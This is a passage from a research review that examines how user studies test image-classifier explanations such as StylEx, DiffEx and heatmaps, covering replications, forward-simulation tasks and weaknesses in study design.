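Van de Geijn and colleagues ran the forced-choice task with 30 people and the verbal description task with 30 others. The forced-choice task covered only the two face classifiers. Its participants scored 0.94 (± 0.031) for gender, close to the original study's 0.96, and 0.978 (± 0.025) for age, compared with 0.983 originally.

The replicators consider the original result verified because their scores lie within one standard deviation of it. This test is lenient. If the standard deviation measures how much scores vary between questions, then the more the original scores varied, the easier the result is to replicate by this test. The baseline scored 0.65 (± 0.18) on cats and dogs, so any score from 0.47 to 0.83 would pass, including one from people who were only guessing.

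Estimating the difference between the two studies is more useful, but that requires the number of answers, which neither team reports. The printed scores and standard deviations help narrow it down. If all 30 people in the replication answered six questions about age and made four mistakes, the score would be 176/180, or 0.978. If two of those mistakes were on one question and the others on two different questions, the standard deviation would be 0.025, as printed. Ten mistakes on six gender questions can also produce the printed score of 0.94 and standard deviation of 0.031. With only four age questions, 117 correct answers out of 120 would give 0.975 and 118 would give 0.983, neither of which matches the printed score.

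Suppose the replication had 170 correct answers out of 180 for gender, and the original had 58 out of 60. If we treat all answers as independent, a rough 95% interval for the difference runs from 3 percentage points higher in the replication to 8 points higher in the original. The two studies agree about as well as we could expect given their size, but the true scores could still differ by several points.

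### Where the pictures came from

The replicators write that they took the age animations for the top four attributes from the supplement to *Explaining in Style*, but the caption of their results table mentions the top six. The six questions they asked fit either number, because four attributes form six pairs and they could have asked one question about each pair. If they used only four attributes, they compared an average over four with an original average over six. Correcting for this would require the original score for each attribute.

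It is less clear how the gender animations were made. According to the article, the team made them with its own version of StylEx, for the top six attributes of the gender classifier. But the only trained model Google had released was for age. The replicators say they could not reproduce the results for the other classifiers because they lacked the trained models and the time to train new ones. The only model they trained was for handwritten digits.

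Perhaps the article swaps the two classifiers, and the team made the age animations itself and took the gender ones from Google's supplement. This would fit the model the team had and also the "top four", because the supplement shows four sample questions from the gender survey. The team may instead have used its own gender classifier to apply AttFind to the age model. This could work in principle. When Lang and colleagues trained a face generator without the gender classifier, AttFind still found attributes that flipped 82.7% of the gender predictions, compared with 83.2% for the full method. But van de Geijn and colleagues describe no gender classifier, so a swap seems more likely.

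On either account, Google had trained the generator that produced all the faces. It must also have trained the one that produced the cats and dogs in the verbal task, where the word counts matched the original study less closely than these scores do. The replication is therefore good evidence that 30 other people recognise the attributes of Google's own models. Some of the photographs may have been new, but the article doesn't say which.

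The team rebuilt StylEx's age model in PyTorch, a different programming framework from the one Google had used. They worked out the network's structure from the released file and copied in the trained values. This was difficult, partly because the two frameworks pad the edges of images differently. Once the rebuilt model worked, AttFind found the same top four attributes for age as in the original study.

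That checks the software and shows that the ranking didn't depend on a quirk of Google's code. It doesn't test a new sample of attributes, because the numbers inside the network were the same. The replicators also found a discrepancy unrelated to their reconstruction. The original paper reports a probability of 17% for one photograph, but both the rebuilt classifier and the one in Google's notebook gave 39%.

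### Training StylEx again

Van de Geijn and colleagues also tried to train StylEx from scratch on small pictures of the handwritten digits 8 and 9. They trained for 50,000 steps, which took about nine hours, while the original was trained for 250,000. Training was unstable, and some runs never produced good reconstructions. In the successful run they illustrate, the classifier labelled every digit an 8, so the generator could not learn the difference from it. The team ran out of time before applying AttFind, and no participant saw these pictures.

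Van der Vleuten and colleagues got further, writing their own training code and training models on three datasets. According to their conference slides, these included the face photographs and leaf pictures Google had used. The face photographs have no official labels, so the team used a different collection, CelebA, for gender labels. Their gender classifier was therefore probably not the same as Google's, which makes this a broader test than retraining alone.

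They then tested coherence and distinctness with 54 participants, using both the forced-choice and verbal description tasks. They concluded that the attributes were identifiable to a certain degree, distinct, and sufficient to flip predictions. In the slides, they say that the support was weaker than in the original study and that their own models' sufficiency scores were much lower.

The main difficulty is that the new models produced images of 64 by 64 pixels instead of 256 by 256. An eyebrow eight pixels thick in the original is only two pixels thick at this size, so a participant could easily miss a change in its thickness. If people recognised fewer attributes, the retrained models might have learned worse attributes, or the same attributes might have been harder to see. The team warns that its results are therefore not directly comparable with the original ones.

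Researchers could separate the two explanations by shrinking Google's original animations to 64 by 64 pixels and showing them to a new group. If this group did about as badly as people who saw the retrained models, the image size would probably be the cause. If it did much better, the training would be the more likely cause.

Van der Vleuten and colleagues used different code, smaller pictures and new models, and people could still identify attributes. This partial success is encouraging, and it is stronger evidence that StylEx works as a method than van de Geijn's closer match to the original results.

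Van der Vleuten and colleagues also measured how realistic the altered pictures were, using the Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares a set of generated pictures with a set of real photographs. A lower value means the two sets are more alike. The distance grew as the team changed more attributes at once. This hardly affects the user studies, where each animation changes only one attribute. It matters more for the sufficiency test, which allows up to ten changes. There, the classifier's prediction might change partly because the picture no longer looks like a normal photograph.

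### Easy tasks are easy to repeat

Language-processing researchers have more experience with such repetitions. In the ReproHum project, teams at different universities repeat published studies in which people judged the output of computer programs. Steen and Markert (2025), in *ReproHum #0744-02*, repeated a study of four programs that rephrase questions. Annotators saw a question with two rephrased versions and chose the version that better preserved the original meaning.

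The repeat study put the same 200 questions to new people, recruited on Prolific instead of Mechanical Turk. A program scored 1 for each comparison it won and −1 for each it lost. The best program averaged 0.58 in the original study and 0.57 in the repeat, while the worst averaged −0.39 in the original and −0.46 in the repeat. All four programs ranked in the same order in both studies.

Steen and Markert then looked for the reason. The best program had copied the question in 46% of cases, which preserves the meaning perfectly. The worst often printed a placeholder in place of a word. The researchers simulated an annotator who prefers exact copies, avoids placeholders and otherwise picks at random. This crude simulation came close to the human scores, although it reversed the order of the two middle programs. The study repeated well in part because many of the judgments were so easy that almost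 anyone would have made the same ones.

The same may be true of the forced-choice task. If most of its distractors were easy to rule out, 30 new people would score as highly as the original participants, even if the test were poor at telling good methods from mediocre ones.

A replication could have checked this by including the baseline, but Van de Geijn and colleagues report no scores for it. Van der Vleuten and colleagues don't list a comparison with Wu and colleagues' method among the five contributions in their abstract. The evidence that people recognise StylEx attributes more easily than the baseline's therefore seems to come from the original study alone. That comparison needs repeating more than the high scores do, because the baseline's results were much more uneven. A new set of photographs or distractors could considerably change the baseline's score of 0.65 on cats and dogs.

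### What a study has to publish

Steen and Markert could repeat the study so closely only because the original researchers gave them the exact batches of questions and the annotation interface, neither of which was public. They also point out that their success applies only to those 200 questions, whereas the original claims should hold for any sample drawn in the same way. For StylEx, the equivalent of a batch is a complete list of trials, showing the four animations in each, their positions on the screen and the correct answer. Researchers would need this list to repeat the survey exactly, and they would need the rule for choosing the photographs and distractors to create a new list.

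Access to individual answers is just as useful when repeating a study. Loakman and Lin (2024), in *ReproHum #0087-01*, repeated a study in which people ranked three explanations of a fact-checker's verdict by how well they covered the important points. One explanation was written by a person and two by programs. Some of the original raters had judged about 80 cases and others 39, while the new raters judged 40. Because the original researchers had shared their raw data, Loakman and Lin could recalculate the original averages for the same 40 cases.

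| Explanation | Original average rank, same 40 cases | Repetition |
|---|---|---|
| Written by a person | 1.47 | 1.58 |
| Program trained to explain and to judge the claim | 1.69 | 1.83 |
| Program trained only to explain | 1.88 | 2.03 |

A lower rank is better, so the order held. But each study had only three raters, and one of the new raters ranked the better program above the human writer. The averages alone would not have shown this. With the same kind of data from Google, van de Geijn and colleagues could have recalculated the original score for just the attributes they tested.

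Replicators also need to know who took part. Loakman and Lin knew little about the original raters except that they were colleagues of the researchers and had experience in fact-checking, so they recruited three doctoral students with similar experience. They published a Human Evaluation Datasheet, a standard form for recording how such a study was run. The StylEx studies would have benefited from one because both leave out details about their participants. Lang and colleagues name the platform they used but not the number of participants. Van de Geijn and colleagues give the number but not how they found them.

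To repeat a study of a method like StylEx, researchers need good records of the survey and a way to make the pictures again. Van der Vleuten and colleagues may have helped most by publishing their code and further details of the training procedure. The next team can start from a working implementation and focus on larger pictures, harder distractors and the missing baseline.

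## Does recognising a change mean understanding the classifier?

People can recognise an attribute that hardly matters to the classifier. In the StylEx study, participants matched the baseline's leaf attributes correctly 91% of the time, about as often as they matched StylEx's. But changing the baseline's attributes flipped the predicted class on only 14.6% of the leaf pictures, compared with 91.2% for StylEx. Someone who had learned to recognise all of the baseline's attributes would still know very little about how the classifier sorts leaves.

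StylEx's attributes can also be easy to recognise yet account for few predictions. On cats and dogs, participants were right 93.3% of the time, but changing the top ten attributes flipped the classifier's prediction for only a quarter of the pictures.

### How many predictions the attributes flip

The percentages of flipped pictures come from the sufficiency test in *Explaining in Style*, in which the researchers changed up to ten attributes at once in each of 1,000 randomly chosen pictures. The middle column is for AttFind with an ordinary generator, trained without the classifier.

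| Classifier | StylEx | AttFind with an ordinary generator | Baseline (Wu and colleagues' method) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retinas with and without macular oedema | 100% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Perceived age | 93.9% | 93.0% | 16.9% |
| Healthy / sick leaves | 91.2% | 58.2% | 14.6% |
| Perceived gender | 83.2% | 82.7% | 14.3% |
| Species of wild cat | 66.7% | 18.9% | 11.8% |
| Cats / dogs | 25.0% | 15.7% | 1.0% |

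Nearly all of StylEx's advantage over the baseline on faces comes from AttFind, while most or all of its advantage on wild cats and retinas depends on training the generator with the classifier.

Several attributes may have to change before a prediction flips. Suppose a classifier's score for "sick" is 3 higher than its score for "healthy", which corresponds to a 95% probability of "sick". Removing the brown spots lowers the difference by 1.2, and the probability falls to 86%. A second change of the same size lowers it to 65% and a third to 35%, so the classifier now outputs "healthy", though none of the changes would have flipped the prediction alone. *Explaining in Style* includes a leaf like this, where three small effects together flip the prediction.

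A low percentage in the table therefore doesn't mean the attributes have no effect. The researchers put the 25% on cats and dogs down to the large visual differences between the two animals, and they could flip the classifier's decision on 94% of the pictures by using 40 attributes. But a viewer would then have to follow 40 changes, and the forced-choice task covered only six.

How well people recognise a change is a poor guide to how often it flips the classifier's decision. Across the four classifiers in the forced-choice task, StylEx's recognition scores ranged only from 0.916 to 0.983, while the share of pictures flipped ranged from 25% to 93.9%. The leaf classifier had the lowest recognition score but the second-highest share of flips.

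### Do the two tests add up?

The StylEx researchers could reply that they never treated recognition as evidence of an effect on the classifier, which is a separate criterion with its own test. This is a good answer to the worry that people might recognise irrelevant attributes, because the sufficiency test catches those.

The forced-choice and verbal-description tests give weaker evidence that people understand the classifier than that they recognise a change. Readers have to infer understanding from the two tests together, and that inference can fail in at least three places.

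The two tests may cover different attributes. Participants saw the top six, while the sufficiency test could change up to ten, so some flips may have needed an attribute that no participant had tried to recognise.

People may also notice a different change from the one that affects the classifier, as in the earlier example of a glasses coordinate that also darkens the skin around the eyes. The attribute would pass both tests even though the viewer's explanation would be wrong.

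Finally, people have to learn the direction and size of the effect, which the user study did not test. The paper's figures show the classifier's probability in the corner of each picture, so a reader can learn that glasses raise the probability of "old".

To find out how often people go wrong at these points, researchers have to ask them about the classifier.

### Noticing the background

Sixt and colleagues built a set of pictures for which they knew what the classifier relied on. The pictures show two invented animals, Peeky and Stretchy, each made of eight blocks. One pair of legs is moved inwards on Peeky and outwards on Stretchy. On some animals these legs are in between, and the colour then gives a clue, because Stretchies are more often red and Peekies more often blue. The shape of the blocks also varies with the kind of animal, but the background and posture do not.

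The researchers then changed one attribute at a time to see which ones the trained classifier had learned to use. Changing the legs flipped 41.7% of the predictions, and changing the colour flipped 7.1%.

Participants had to say whether each of five attributes was relevant or irrelevant to "the system", so guessing would give 50% accuracy. All had a university degree and had to watch three tutorial videos and pass comprehension tests. After exclusions, 192 of the 240 participants remained, split into three groups. One group saw 50 ordinary pictures sorted by the classifier's score. Another saw counterfactual images in which an animal changed gradually as its score moved from one class towards the other. The third saw pictures with highlighted regions that stood for automatically discovered concepts.

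| Attribute | Relevant to the classifier? | Sorted pictures | Counterfactual images | Concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position of the legs | yes | 85.9% | 100% | 45.8% |
| Colour of the animal | yes | 59.2% | 82.3% | 32.2% |
| Shape of the blocks | yes | 93.0% | 90.3% | 32.2% |
| Background | no | 95.8% | 79.0% | 18.6% |
| Posture | no | 70.4% | 71.0% | 32.2% |
| All five | | 80.8% | 84.5% | 32.2% |

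Overall, the counterfactual images did not help significantly more than the sorted pictures. They made it easier to discover that the legs and the colour mattered, but they also misled some people about the background.

In their written reasons, 29 people in the counterfactual group said that they saw no change in the background and concluded that it was irrelevant. Another 21 noticed a change, and 12 of them took this as a sign that the background was relevant. The other nine thought the change was too small to matter.

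The 21 people were right that the background changed. Sixt and colleagues trained another network to measure the attributes, and it found a slight change in the background, 0.045 compared with 0.662 for the legs. "Background" would therefore have been a correct answer if the researchers had only asked what was changing, yet more than half of the 21 drew the wrong conclusion from that change. With so few people, the true share could be from about 37% to 76% (95% Wilson interval), but even 37% would be a serious problem for anyone who treats recognition as understanding.

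The attributes that the answer key counts as irrelevant still changed some predictions. Changing the background flipped 2.6% of them and changing the posture about 3.5%, compared with 3.9% for the shape of the blocks, which counts as relevant. Changing the shape tended to push the score in a predictable direction, whereas changing the background pushed it either way, so "irrelevant" here means only that an attribute had no consistent effect. The 12 participants could not have known about these effects from the pictures, so their reasoning was still faulty.

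StylEx should be less prone to this error. The counterfactual images in Sixt and colleagues' study changed everything connected with the classifier's score at once. A StylEx animation changes only one coordinate, which AttFind chose for its large average effect. The problem would return if that coordinate had a visible side effect, like the darker skin that comes with the glasses.

Many participants also expected a relevant attribute to fit every picture, so when they saw both red and blue Stretchies, they concluded that colour could not matter. Most people who reasoned this way missed the colour bias. StylEx viewers could make the same mistake, because an attribute that has a large effect on average can have little effect in some photographs.

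The concept group did far worse than guessing, with four out of five members thinking the background was relevant. The written answers show that some participants struggled to work out how a highlighted region could explain whether an attribute was relevant. In Ghorbani and colleagues' earlier study, participants found the intruder among concept segments 99% of the time. That study used a different method and ordinary photographs, so the results aren't directly comparable, but they show that accuracy can differ widely between the two kinds of question.

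### Which picture would score higher?

Researchers can ask people what the classifier would do with two particular pictures, rather than what matters in general. Shitole, Li and colleagues (2020) used this question in *One Explanation is Not Enough* to test an explanation they call a structured attention graph.

To make the graph, they divide a photograph into 49 patches and search for small groups of patches that, on their own, keep the classifier at least 90% as confident as it was with the whole picture. A photograph of a goldfinch, for example, can have several such groups in different places. The graph shows up to three of them and, below each one, how the classifier's confidence changes as patches are removed one at a time. A large drop suggests that the removed patch was important.

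Sixty engineering students each answered questions about ten photographs. They saw two copies of a photograph with different parts covered and had to choose the copy that the classifier would more confidently assign to the original class. They answered first without an explanation and then with either the graph or one of two kinds of heatmap.

Participants answered an average of 8.6 of the ten questions correctly with the graph, and 5.4 and 5.3 with the heatmaps. Guessing would give 5. If each group had 20 people, neither heatmap score is clearly better than guessing.

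Most people can probably tell that a heatmap highlights a bird's head. This helped little here, because people had to judge how much of the classifier's confidence would remain if the head stayed and the wing disappeared. The graph shows information about combinations of parts, which a single heatmap leaves out.

The graph group may have had an easier task than its score suggests. The explanation stayed on the screen, and participants could click on an answer to highlight the parts of the graph that overlapped with it. The graph showed pictures similar to those in the question, though not identical, with the classifier's confidence beside them. Participants could therefore do well by looking up the most similar picture. Shitole and colleagues tested 40 more people with reduced versions, and scores fell significantly when they removed either the clicking or the lower levels of the graph. This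 shows that both parts helped, but not that anyone learned something they could apply to another photograph.

The question would suit StylEx well. After studying the age animations, a participant could compare two altered versions of a new portrait, one with glasses and one with whiter hair, and say which one the classifier would rate as older. Someone who can only recognise the two changes would have to guess.

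Some researchers call this counterfactual simulation. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) traces the usage to Hase and Bansal (2020), for whom the participant sees an input, the model's output and an explanation, and then predicts the output for a changed input. (Doshi-Velez and Kim use the same term for the reverse task, in which people name the change.)

### Predicting the classifier's answers

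In their 2021 study of heatmaps, Colin and colleagues designed a forward simulation test that rules out several ways of getting the right answer without understanding the classifier.

In each of three rounds, participants studied five pictures and predicted the classifier's output for seven new ones. The researchers hid the heatmaps during the predictions because an explanation can reveal the answer. For instance, if a method always coloured wolves red and huskies blue, people could tell the prediction from the colour without learning what it was based on.

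People can also predict an accurate classifier's answers by knowing the right answers themselves. For the huskies and wolves and for the two fox species, the researchers therefore made sure that the classifier was wrong on half of the pictures, so a participant who always named the real animal would score only 50%. StylEx's classifiers were at least 95% accurate, so anyone who can tell a cat from a dog could predict nearly all of the cat-and-dog classifier's answers without seeing an animation. A similar test of StylEx would need pictures that the classifier gets wrong, or altered pictures on which a person's own judgement is no help.

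To score an explanation, Colin and colleagues divide the accuracy of people who trained with it by the accuracy of people who trained without it:

Utility = P(ψ⁽ᴷ⁾(x) = f(x)) / P(ψ⁽⁰⁾(x) = f(x))

Here f(x) is the classifier's answer for picture x, ψ⁽ᴷ⁾(x) is the prediction of a person who has studied K examples with explanations, and ψ⁽⁰⁾(x) is the prediction of a person who has studied the same examples without them. A value of 1 means the explanation made no difference. Grad-CAM, the best heatmap method for huskies and wolves, ended at 84.1% accuracy, against 62.9% without explanations, which gives a value of 1.34.

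Heatmaps also helped with photographs of leaves from two plant families that people cannot distinguish by shape. In the last round, participants who had trained without heatmaps were right 78.6% of the time, while those who had trained with SmoothGrad, the best method, were right 86.3% of the time. Grad-CAM, which had done so well on the wolves, reached only 82.4%. Because an explanation method can be useful for one classifier and much less so for another, general claims about a method call for caution.

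One group saw heatmaps that only marked eye-catching parts of the picture and had nothing to do with the classifier. Its members ended at 61.4% on the wolves and 80.2% on the leaves, close to the results of people who saw no heatmaps. The benefit of the real heatmaps therefore didn't come from colourful pictures making people pay more attention.

The study also compared a computed measure, faithfulness, with how useful the heatmaps were to people. Colin and colleagues scored each heatmap method on faithfulness by deleting the pixels it marked as important and recording how far the classifier's score fell. More faithful heatmaps were no more useful to people, and some of the most faithful methods were among the least useful. StylEx attributes could likewise pass the sufficiency test without helping anyone predict the classifier's output. The comparison isn't exact, since StylEx attributes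 had also passed a recognition test and the heatmaps had not. Still, the result is a reason to measure understanding directly instead of inferring it from separate scores.

Forward simulation can be too hard a test. Sixt and colleagues chose their relevance question partly because participants in an earlier study by Alqaraawi and colleagues had predicted a network's outputs with low accuracy. A person may learn that glasses make the classifier output "old" and still fail to predict its output for a portrait with glasses, smooth skin and dark hair, because that depends on the combined effect of all three features. Someone with a low score may therefore still understand part of how the classifier works.

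A high score also doesn't prove that people have found the classifier's rule. Someone who believes that the wolf classifier responds to white pixels will make the same predictions as someone who believes it responds to snow, unless an image contains something else white, such as a wall.

### Telling right predictions from wrong ones

People often want an explanation to help them decide whether to trust a prediction. In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) tested explanations for this purpose with 950 people on Mechanical Turk, 50 for each combination of method and task.

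In the main task, participants saw a photograph of a bird and four possible predictions, each with its own explanation, and had to pick the correct prediction. The researchers hid the species names, so participants had only the explanations to go on, and guessing would be right 25% of the time. For two of the methods, Grad-CAM and BagNet, the researchers also asked which of the four predictions the classifier had actually made. BagNet is a classifier that adds up evidence from small regions and can show it as a heatmap.

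| Question | Classifier was right | Classifier was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM: which species is correct? | 71.2% | 26.4% |
| Grad-CAM: which species did the classifier choose? | 69.2% | 53.6% |
| BagNet: which species is correct? | 45.6% | 32.0% |
| BagNet: which species did the classifier choose? | 50.4% | 30.0% |

The two questions had different answers only when the classifier was wrong. In those cases, people shown Grad-CAM could identify the classifier's choice about half the time, but they did no better than chance at finding the correct species. They had learned something about the classifier but could not use it to correct its mistakes.

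The BagNet result is surprising because the second question should have been easy. BagNet always chooses the class whose heatmap contains the most evidence, so participants only had to find the reddest of four heatmaps. According to Kim and colleagues, the four probably looked too similar. This is a failure of distinctness, as StylEx uses the term, and it shows why recognising differences matters even though it isn't enough for understanding the classifier.

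In a separate task that showed one prediction at a time, participants accepted 67.2% of the wrong predictions that came with a Grad-CAM heatmap. They could presumably see which part of the bird the heatmap marked, which may have made the prediction more convincing.

Two other methods in the study, ProtoPNet and ProtoTree, compare parts of the photograph with prototypes, which are small patches from the training pictures. Participants picked the correct species 54.5% of the time with ProtoPNet and 33.8% with ProtoTree. ProtoTree arranges its comparisons in a decision tree. Participants understood the tree itself, answering 86.5% of the questions about a simple example correctly, but their judgements of how similar two patches were barely correlated with ProtoTree's own similarity scores (a correlation of 0.06). A person can therefore see both patches clearly without knowing which shared features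 the classifier's score is based on.

Some of the poor performance may be due to how the researchers presented the explanations. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* criticises HIVE for splitting the prototypes by class and hiding how strongly each one responds, because these classifiers do not reach decisions that way. Kim and colleagues had simplified the explanations because pilot participants found the full versions overwhelming. A ProtoTree contains 511 decision points, for example, and participants made only the last two decisions. The scores therefore apply to simplified explanations, though the full versions would hardly have been easier to follow.

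### Rebuilding a picture with sliders

A viewer of StylEx animations has to understand an image generator as well as a classifier. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Generative Models by Interactive Reconstruction* (Ross, Chen and colleagues, 2021) presents a test of how well people understand a generator on its own.

The participant sees two pictures from the same generator and a set of controls, one for each number the generator uses. Moving a control immediately changes the first picture. The participant tries to make it match the second, and the question ends when the distance between the two falls below a threshold. If the controls have clear meanings, a participant who sees that the shape needs to be larger and further left can adjust only the size and horizontal position controls, but if every control changes everything, the participant has to experiment.

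One of the researchers' datasets shows how this works with a curve instead of a photograph. The height of the curve at time t is

x(t) = z₁t + z₂ + z₃ sin(z₄t + z₅)

so z₁ sets the slope, z₂ the starting level, and the other three the size, speed and position of a wave. A generator that uses these five numbers directly has controls that a person can learn. A neural network trained on the same curves may also use five numbers, but mix slope and wave together in each of them.

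Ross and colleagues compared their reconstruction test with one in which people guess the value of one control at a time, using examples of what it does. On artificial data, the reconstruction test was much more reliable at distinguishing generators with clear controls from generators with mixed controls. They had expected this because people who see controls only in isolation do not learn how they interact. Both StylEx tasks also show one coordinate at a time.

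Someone who could rebuild any portrait by adjusting StylEx's coordinates would understand the generator very well but might know nothing about the age classifier. Researchers could easily extend the test by replacing the target picture with a target output, asking participants to get the classifier to output "old" in as few moves as possible. The researchers would have to hide the classifier's score until the end, or participants could succeed by trial and error.

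### Tests of counterfactual images, and newer work

Few researchers have tested image counterfactuals in any of these ways. *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images* (Delaney, Pakrashi and colleagues, 2022) cites a survey in which 36 of 127 papers on counterfactual explanations included any user evaluation, and most of these evaluations used tabular data rather than images. One exception, according to Sixt and colleagues, is a 2020 study in which Mertes and colleagues tested counterfactual images with a forward prediction task.

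Researchers who run such tests on pictures often use too few participants. Akula and colleagues reported that people agreed with an image classifier's predictions far more often when given explanations from their counterfactual method, CoCoX, than when given none. But they divided 20 experts among ten conditions, so the experts' result for CoCoX came from two people who judged five pictures each. Delaney and colleagues rightly call such evidence indicative at best.

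Delaney and colleagues asked 42 people to make their own counterfactual images. Participants saw handwritten digits that a classifier had mislabelled and edited each one so that the classifier would label it correctly. They tended to make large changes that brought the digit closer to a typical example of its class, whereas many algorithms look for the smallest change that works. People who expect an explanation to show a typical member of the other class may misread an animation in which only a small detail changes. They might recognise the detail but doubt that something so minor could matter, as some of Sixt and colleagues' participants did with the background.

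Recent forward simulation studies have tended to use data other than pictures. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026), participants predicted whether an AI would assign a graph of values over time to class A or class B. During training they saw graphs with heatmaps, and the researchers varied how much of the heatmap overlapped with the part of the graph that determined the class, from 100% down to 55%. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) used forward simulation to test language models' explanations of their own answers. The design of the heatmap study would be valuable for pictures too. StylEx researchers could show one group animations of attributes that affect the classifier and another group equally recognisable animations of attributes that do not. If both groups predicted the classifier's output equally well, recognising the attributes would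 not be helping them understand it.

The nearest recent equivalent for image models is the 2026 clicking experiment by Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues. Participants predicted where in a photograph a feature would be active, so they were predicting the activity of one part of the network rather than its final answer.

*When more precision is worse* (2026) comes closer to Sixt and colleagues' question. Its participants evaluated explanations showing which concepts an AI had used to classify a scene. They did not seem to care whether an explanation suggested that the AI had used the background in its decision. They apparently gave the background too little weight, whereas Sixt and colleagues' participants had sometimes given it too much. Both groups had trouble using what an explanation displayed to reach a sound judgement about the AI.

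### What each task is evidence for

A high score supports a different conclusion in each of these tasks.

| Task | What a high score shows | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Forced choice between animations | People can match the attribute on a new picture and tell it from the distractors | Whether the attribute affects the classifier |
| Verbal description | People share a word for something that changes | Whether this is the change that affects the output |
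| Judging relevance | People know which attributes the classifier relies on | How strong each effect is, and in which direction |
| Choosing the altered picture with the higher score | People can compare the effects of specific changes | Whether they could do so on other pictures, if the explanation stayed in view |
| Forward simulation with the explanation hidden | People have learned a rule that predicts the classifier on similar pictures | Whether the classifier uses the same rule |
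| Picking the correct prediction | People can use the explanation to find the right answer | Whether they could predict the classifier without it |
| Reconstruction | People can control the generator | Anything about the classifier |

The forced-choice task can still help show why people fail at other tasks. If participants cannot predict how glasses affect the age classifier, they may have missed the glasses or misjudged their effect. Better animations would help only with the first problem. Researchers could separate the two by giving the same people both the forced-choice and prediction tasks for each attribute, then counting how often someone recognises the change but gets its effect wrong.

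## Can ratings or AI models replace these tasks?

Both StylEx tasks are laborious. Someone has to pick distractors for the forced-choice task and decide whether "brow" and "eyebrow" count as the same answer in the verbal task. Researchers have tried two alternatives that avoid this work. One asks participants for a rating from 1 to 5, and the other has a computer model answer in their place.

### Rating a change that already has a name

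*Explaining in Diffusion* (Kazimi, Allada and Yanardag, 2024) presents DiffEx, a method that starts with named attributes, whereas StylEx finds a coordinate first and people name it afterwards. GPT-4, a language model that can also process images, uses a few sample pictures to list attributes that might matter, such as "beard" and its subtypes "goatee" and "full beard". A diffusion model, a newer kind of image generator that follows written instructions, then edits photographs to show each attribute. DiffEx keeps the attributes whose edits produce the highest classifier scores.

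With this method, nobody has to work out what to call a change, but somebody still has to check that the picture matches the name. The supplement to *Explaining in Diffusion* includes examples where the editing program failed to produce a proper mole, nose ring or big earlobes.

In their first user study, Kazimi and colleagues showed 50 people on Prolific pairs of original and edited pictures of birds and faces. (The paper mentions ten attributes per domain, while the supplement mentions eight pairs.) For each pair, participants rated from 1 to 5 how likely it was that the edited picture reflected "the intended change (e.g., beak color)". They used the same range to rate disentanglement, defined in the question as changing only the desired feature and leaving unrelated areas alone.

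| | Birds | Faces |
|---|---|---|
| Edit quality | 3.386 ± 0.223 | 3.659 ± 0.248 |
| Disentanglement | 3.163 ± 0.197 | 3.204 ± 0.213 |

Kazimi and colleagues conclude that the edits reflected the intended attributes while minimising unrelated changes. That is generous, because the middle of the scale is 3 and the disentanglement ratings are barely on the favourable side. A 3.2 is also hard to interpret because nobody knows how people would have rated useless edits, whereas the forced-choice task has a chance level for comparison.

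The bigger problem is that the question reveals the answer. Someone who reads "beak color" will look at the beak, compare the two colors and perhaps find a difference they would otherwise have missed. The StylEx tasks test whether people notice the change without that prompt. A person who would have written "the bird looks sharper" in the verbal task can still give the edit a 4 for beak color.

Researchers could test how much the hint matters by naming the wrong attribute on some trials. If people see an edited beak, read "throat color" and still answer 3.2, then a 3.4 for the right name is very weak evidence that they understood the explanation. If wrong names get ratings near 1, the ratings do depend on whether the name matches the edit.

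Ratings have one advantage here, because the disentanglement question is directly about side effects, which the verbal task can miss. I would keep that question in some form, though it would be more useful to ask people to list or click on everything else that changed, since a developer can't tell from a rating of 3 what went wrong.

### Four options, one of them already on the screen

The second DiffEx study looks much more like a StylEx task. Thirty-five Prolific participants saw an original and an edited picture of a bird and chose which of four attributes explained the edit, so guessing would give 25% accuracy. In the supplement's example, the options are feather texture, beak shape, beak colour and eye colour. The study compared three methods on eight attributes.

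| Method | What the method added to the edited picture | Average correct |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | A heatmap | 53% |
| StylEx | Nothing | 76.5% |
| DiffEx | The name of the attribute | 88.4% |

Participants in the DiffEx condition could therefore score 100% without looking at the picture, by reading the name beside it and finding the same name among the options. Given that, 88.4% is surprisingly low. Some people may have been careless, and others may have looked at the picture, disagreed with the label and chosen something else.

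StylEx leaves the labelling to its users, whereas DiffEx supplies a label automatically, and Kazimi and colleagues give this as the reason for the difference. An automatic label is convenient, but if it explains the difference, the study measures that convenience and can't show that DiffEx's pictures are clearer.

The user study may not have compared two sets of pictures. A table elsewhere in the paper lists the attributes that StylEx found for birds: the colours of the belly, upperparts, beak, head and breast, and the wing pattern. But the study scores StylEx on crest presence, beak shape, throat colour, feather texture and eye colour, none of which is on that list. Most likely, all three conditions used DiffEx's edits, and "StylEx" means an edit without a label. If so, the 12-point gap between the two methods is the effect of showing people the answer, and the 76.5% is the most interesting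 figure in the study's table because it shows how often people can identify one of DiffEx's edits without being told what it is.

The heatmap result makes more sense. In the supplement's example, the edit changed the beak's shape, but Grad-CAM highlighted both the wing and the beak. Even if it had highlighted only the beak, people would still have had to choose between beak shape and beak colour.

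The format is worth borrowing because a list of four names removes the need to merge synonyms and, unlike a rating, has a right answer. But the list supplies the vocabulary, so researchers can't tell which word people would have chosen on their own. For a fair comparison, researchers would have to hide the label in every condition or show it in every condition.

### Which explanation do you prefer?

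Other researchers have asked people to compare explanations. In *DiG-IN*, Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein (2023) use a diffusion model to turn a photograph of one category, such as a church, into a similar photograph that the classifier assigns to another, such as a mosque. They compared their images with those of an older method, DVCE, using 30 randomly chosen image pairs, after excluding cases where either method left the classifier less than 80% confident in the new category.

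Thirty unpaid volunteers each judged between 1 and 30 pairs. For every pair, they saw the original photograph, four real photographs of the target category, and the two counterfactual images in random order without the methods' names.

| Question | DVCE | DiG-IN |
|---|---|---|
| Is the image realistic? | 40.4% | 76.0% |
| Does it show meaningful features of the target class? | 63.7% | 81.3% |
| Does it change mainly the class object? | 73.8% | 89.1% |
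| Which image is better? | 18.1% | 59.5% |

In the remaining 22.5% of comparisons, people rated the two images as equally good.

This small study tests image quality carefully, and its blind comparison is fairer than the one in *Explaining in Diffusion*. Asking people to name a single attribute would also make little sense for a method that changes an entire object. But the task had no wrong answers, and a volunteer might choose the more realistic mosque without being able to say which features the classifier had used.

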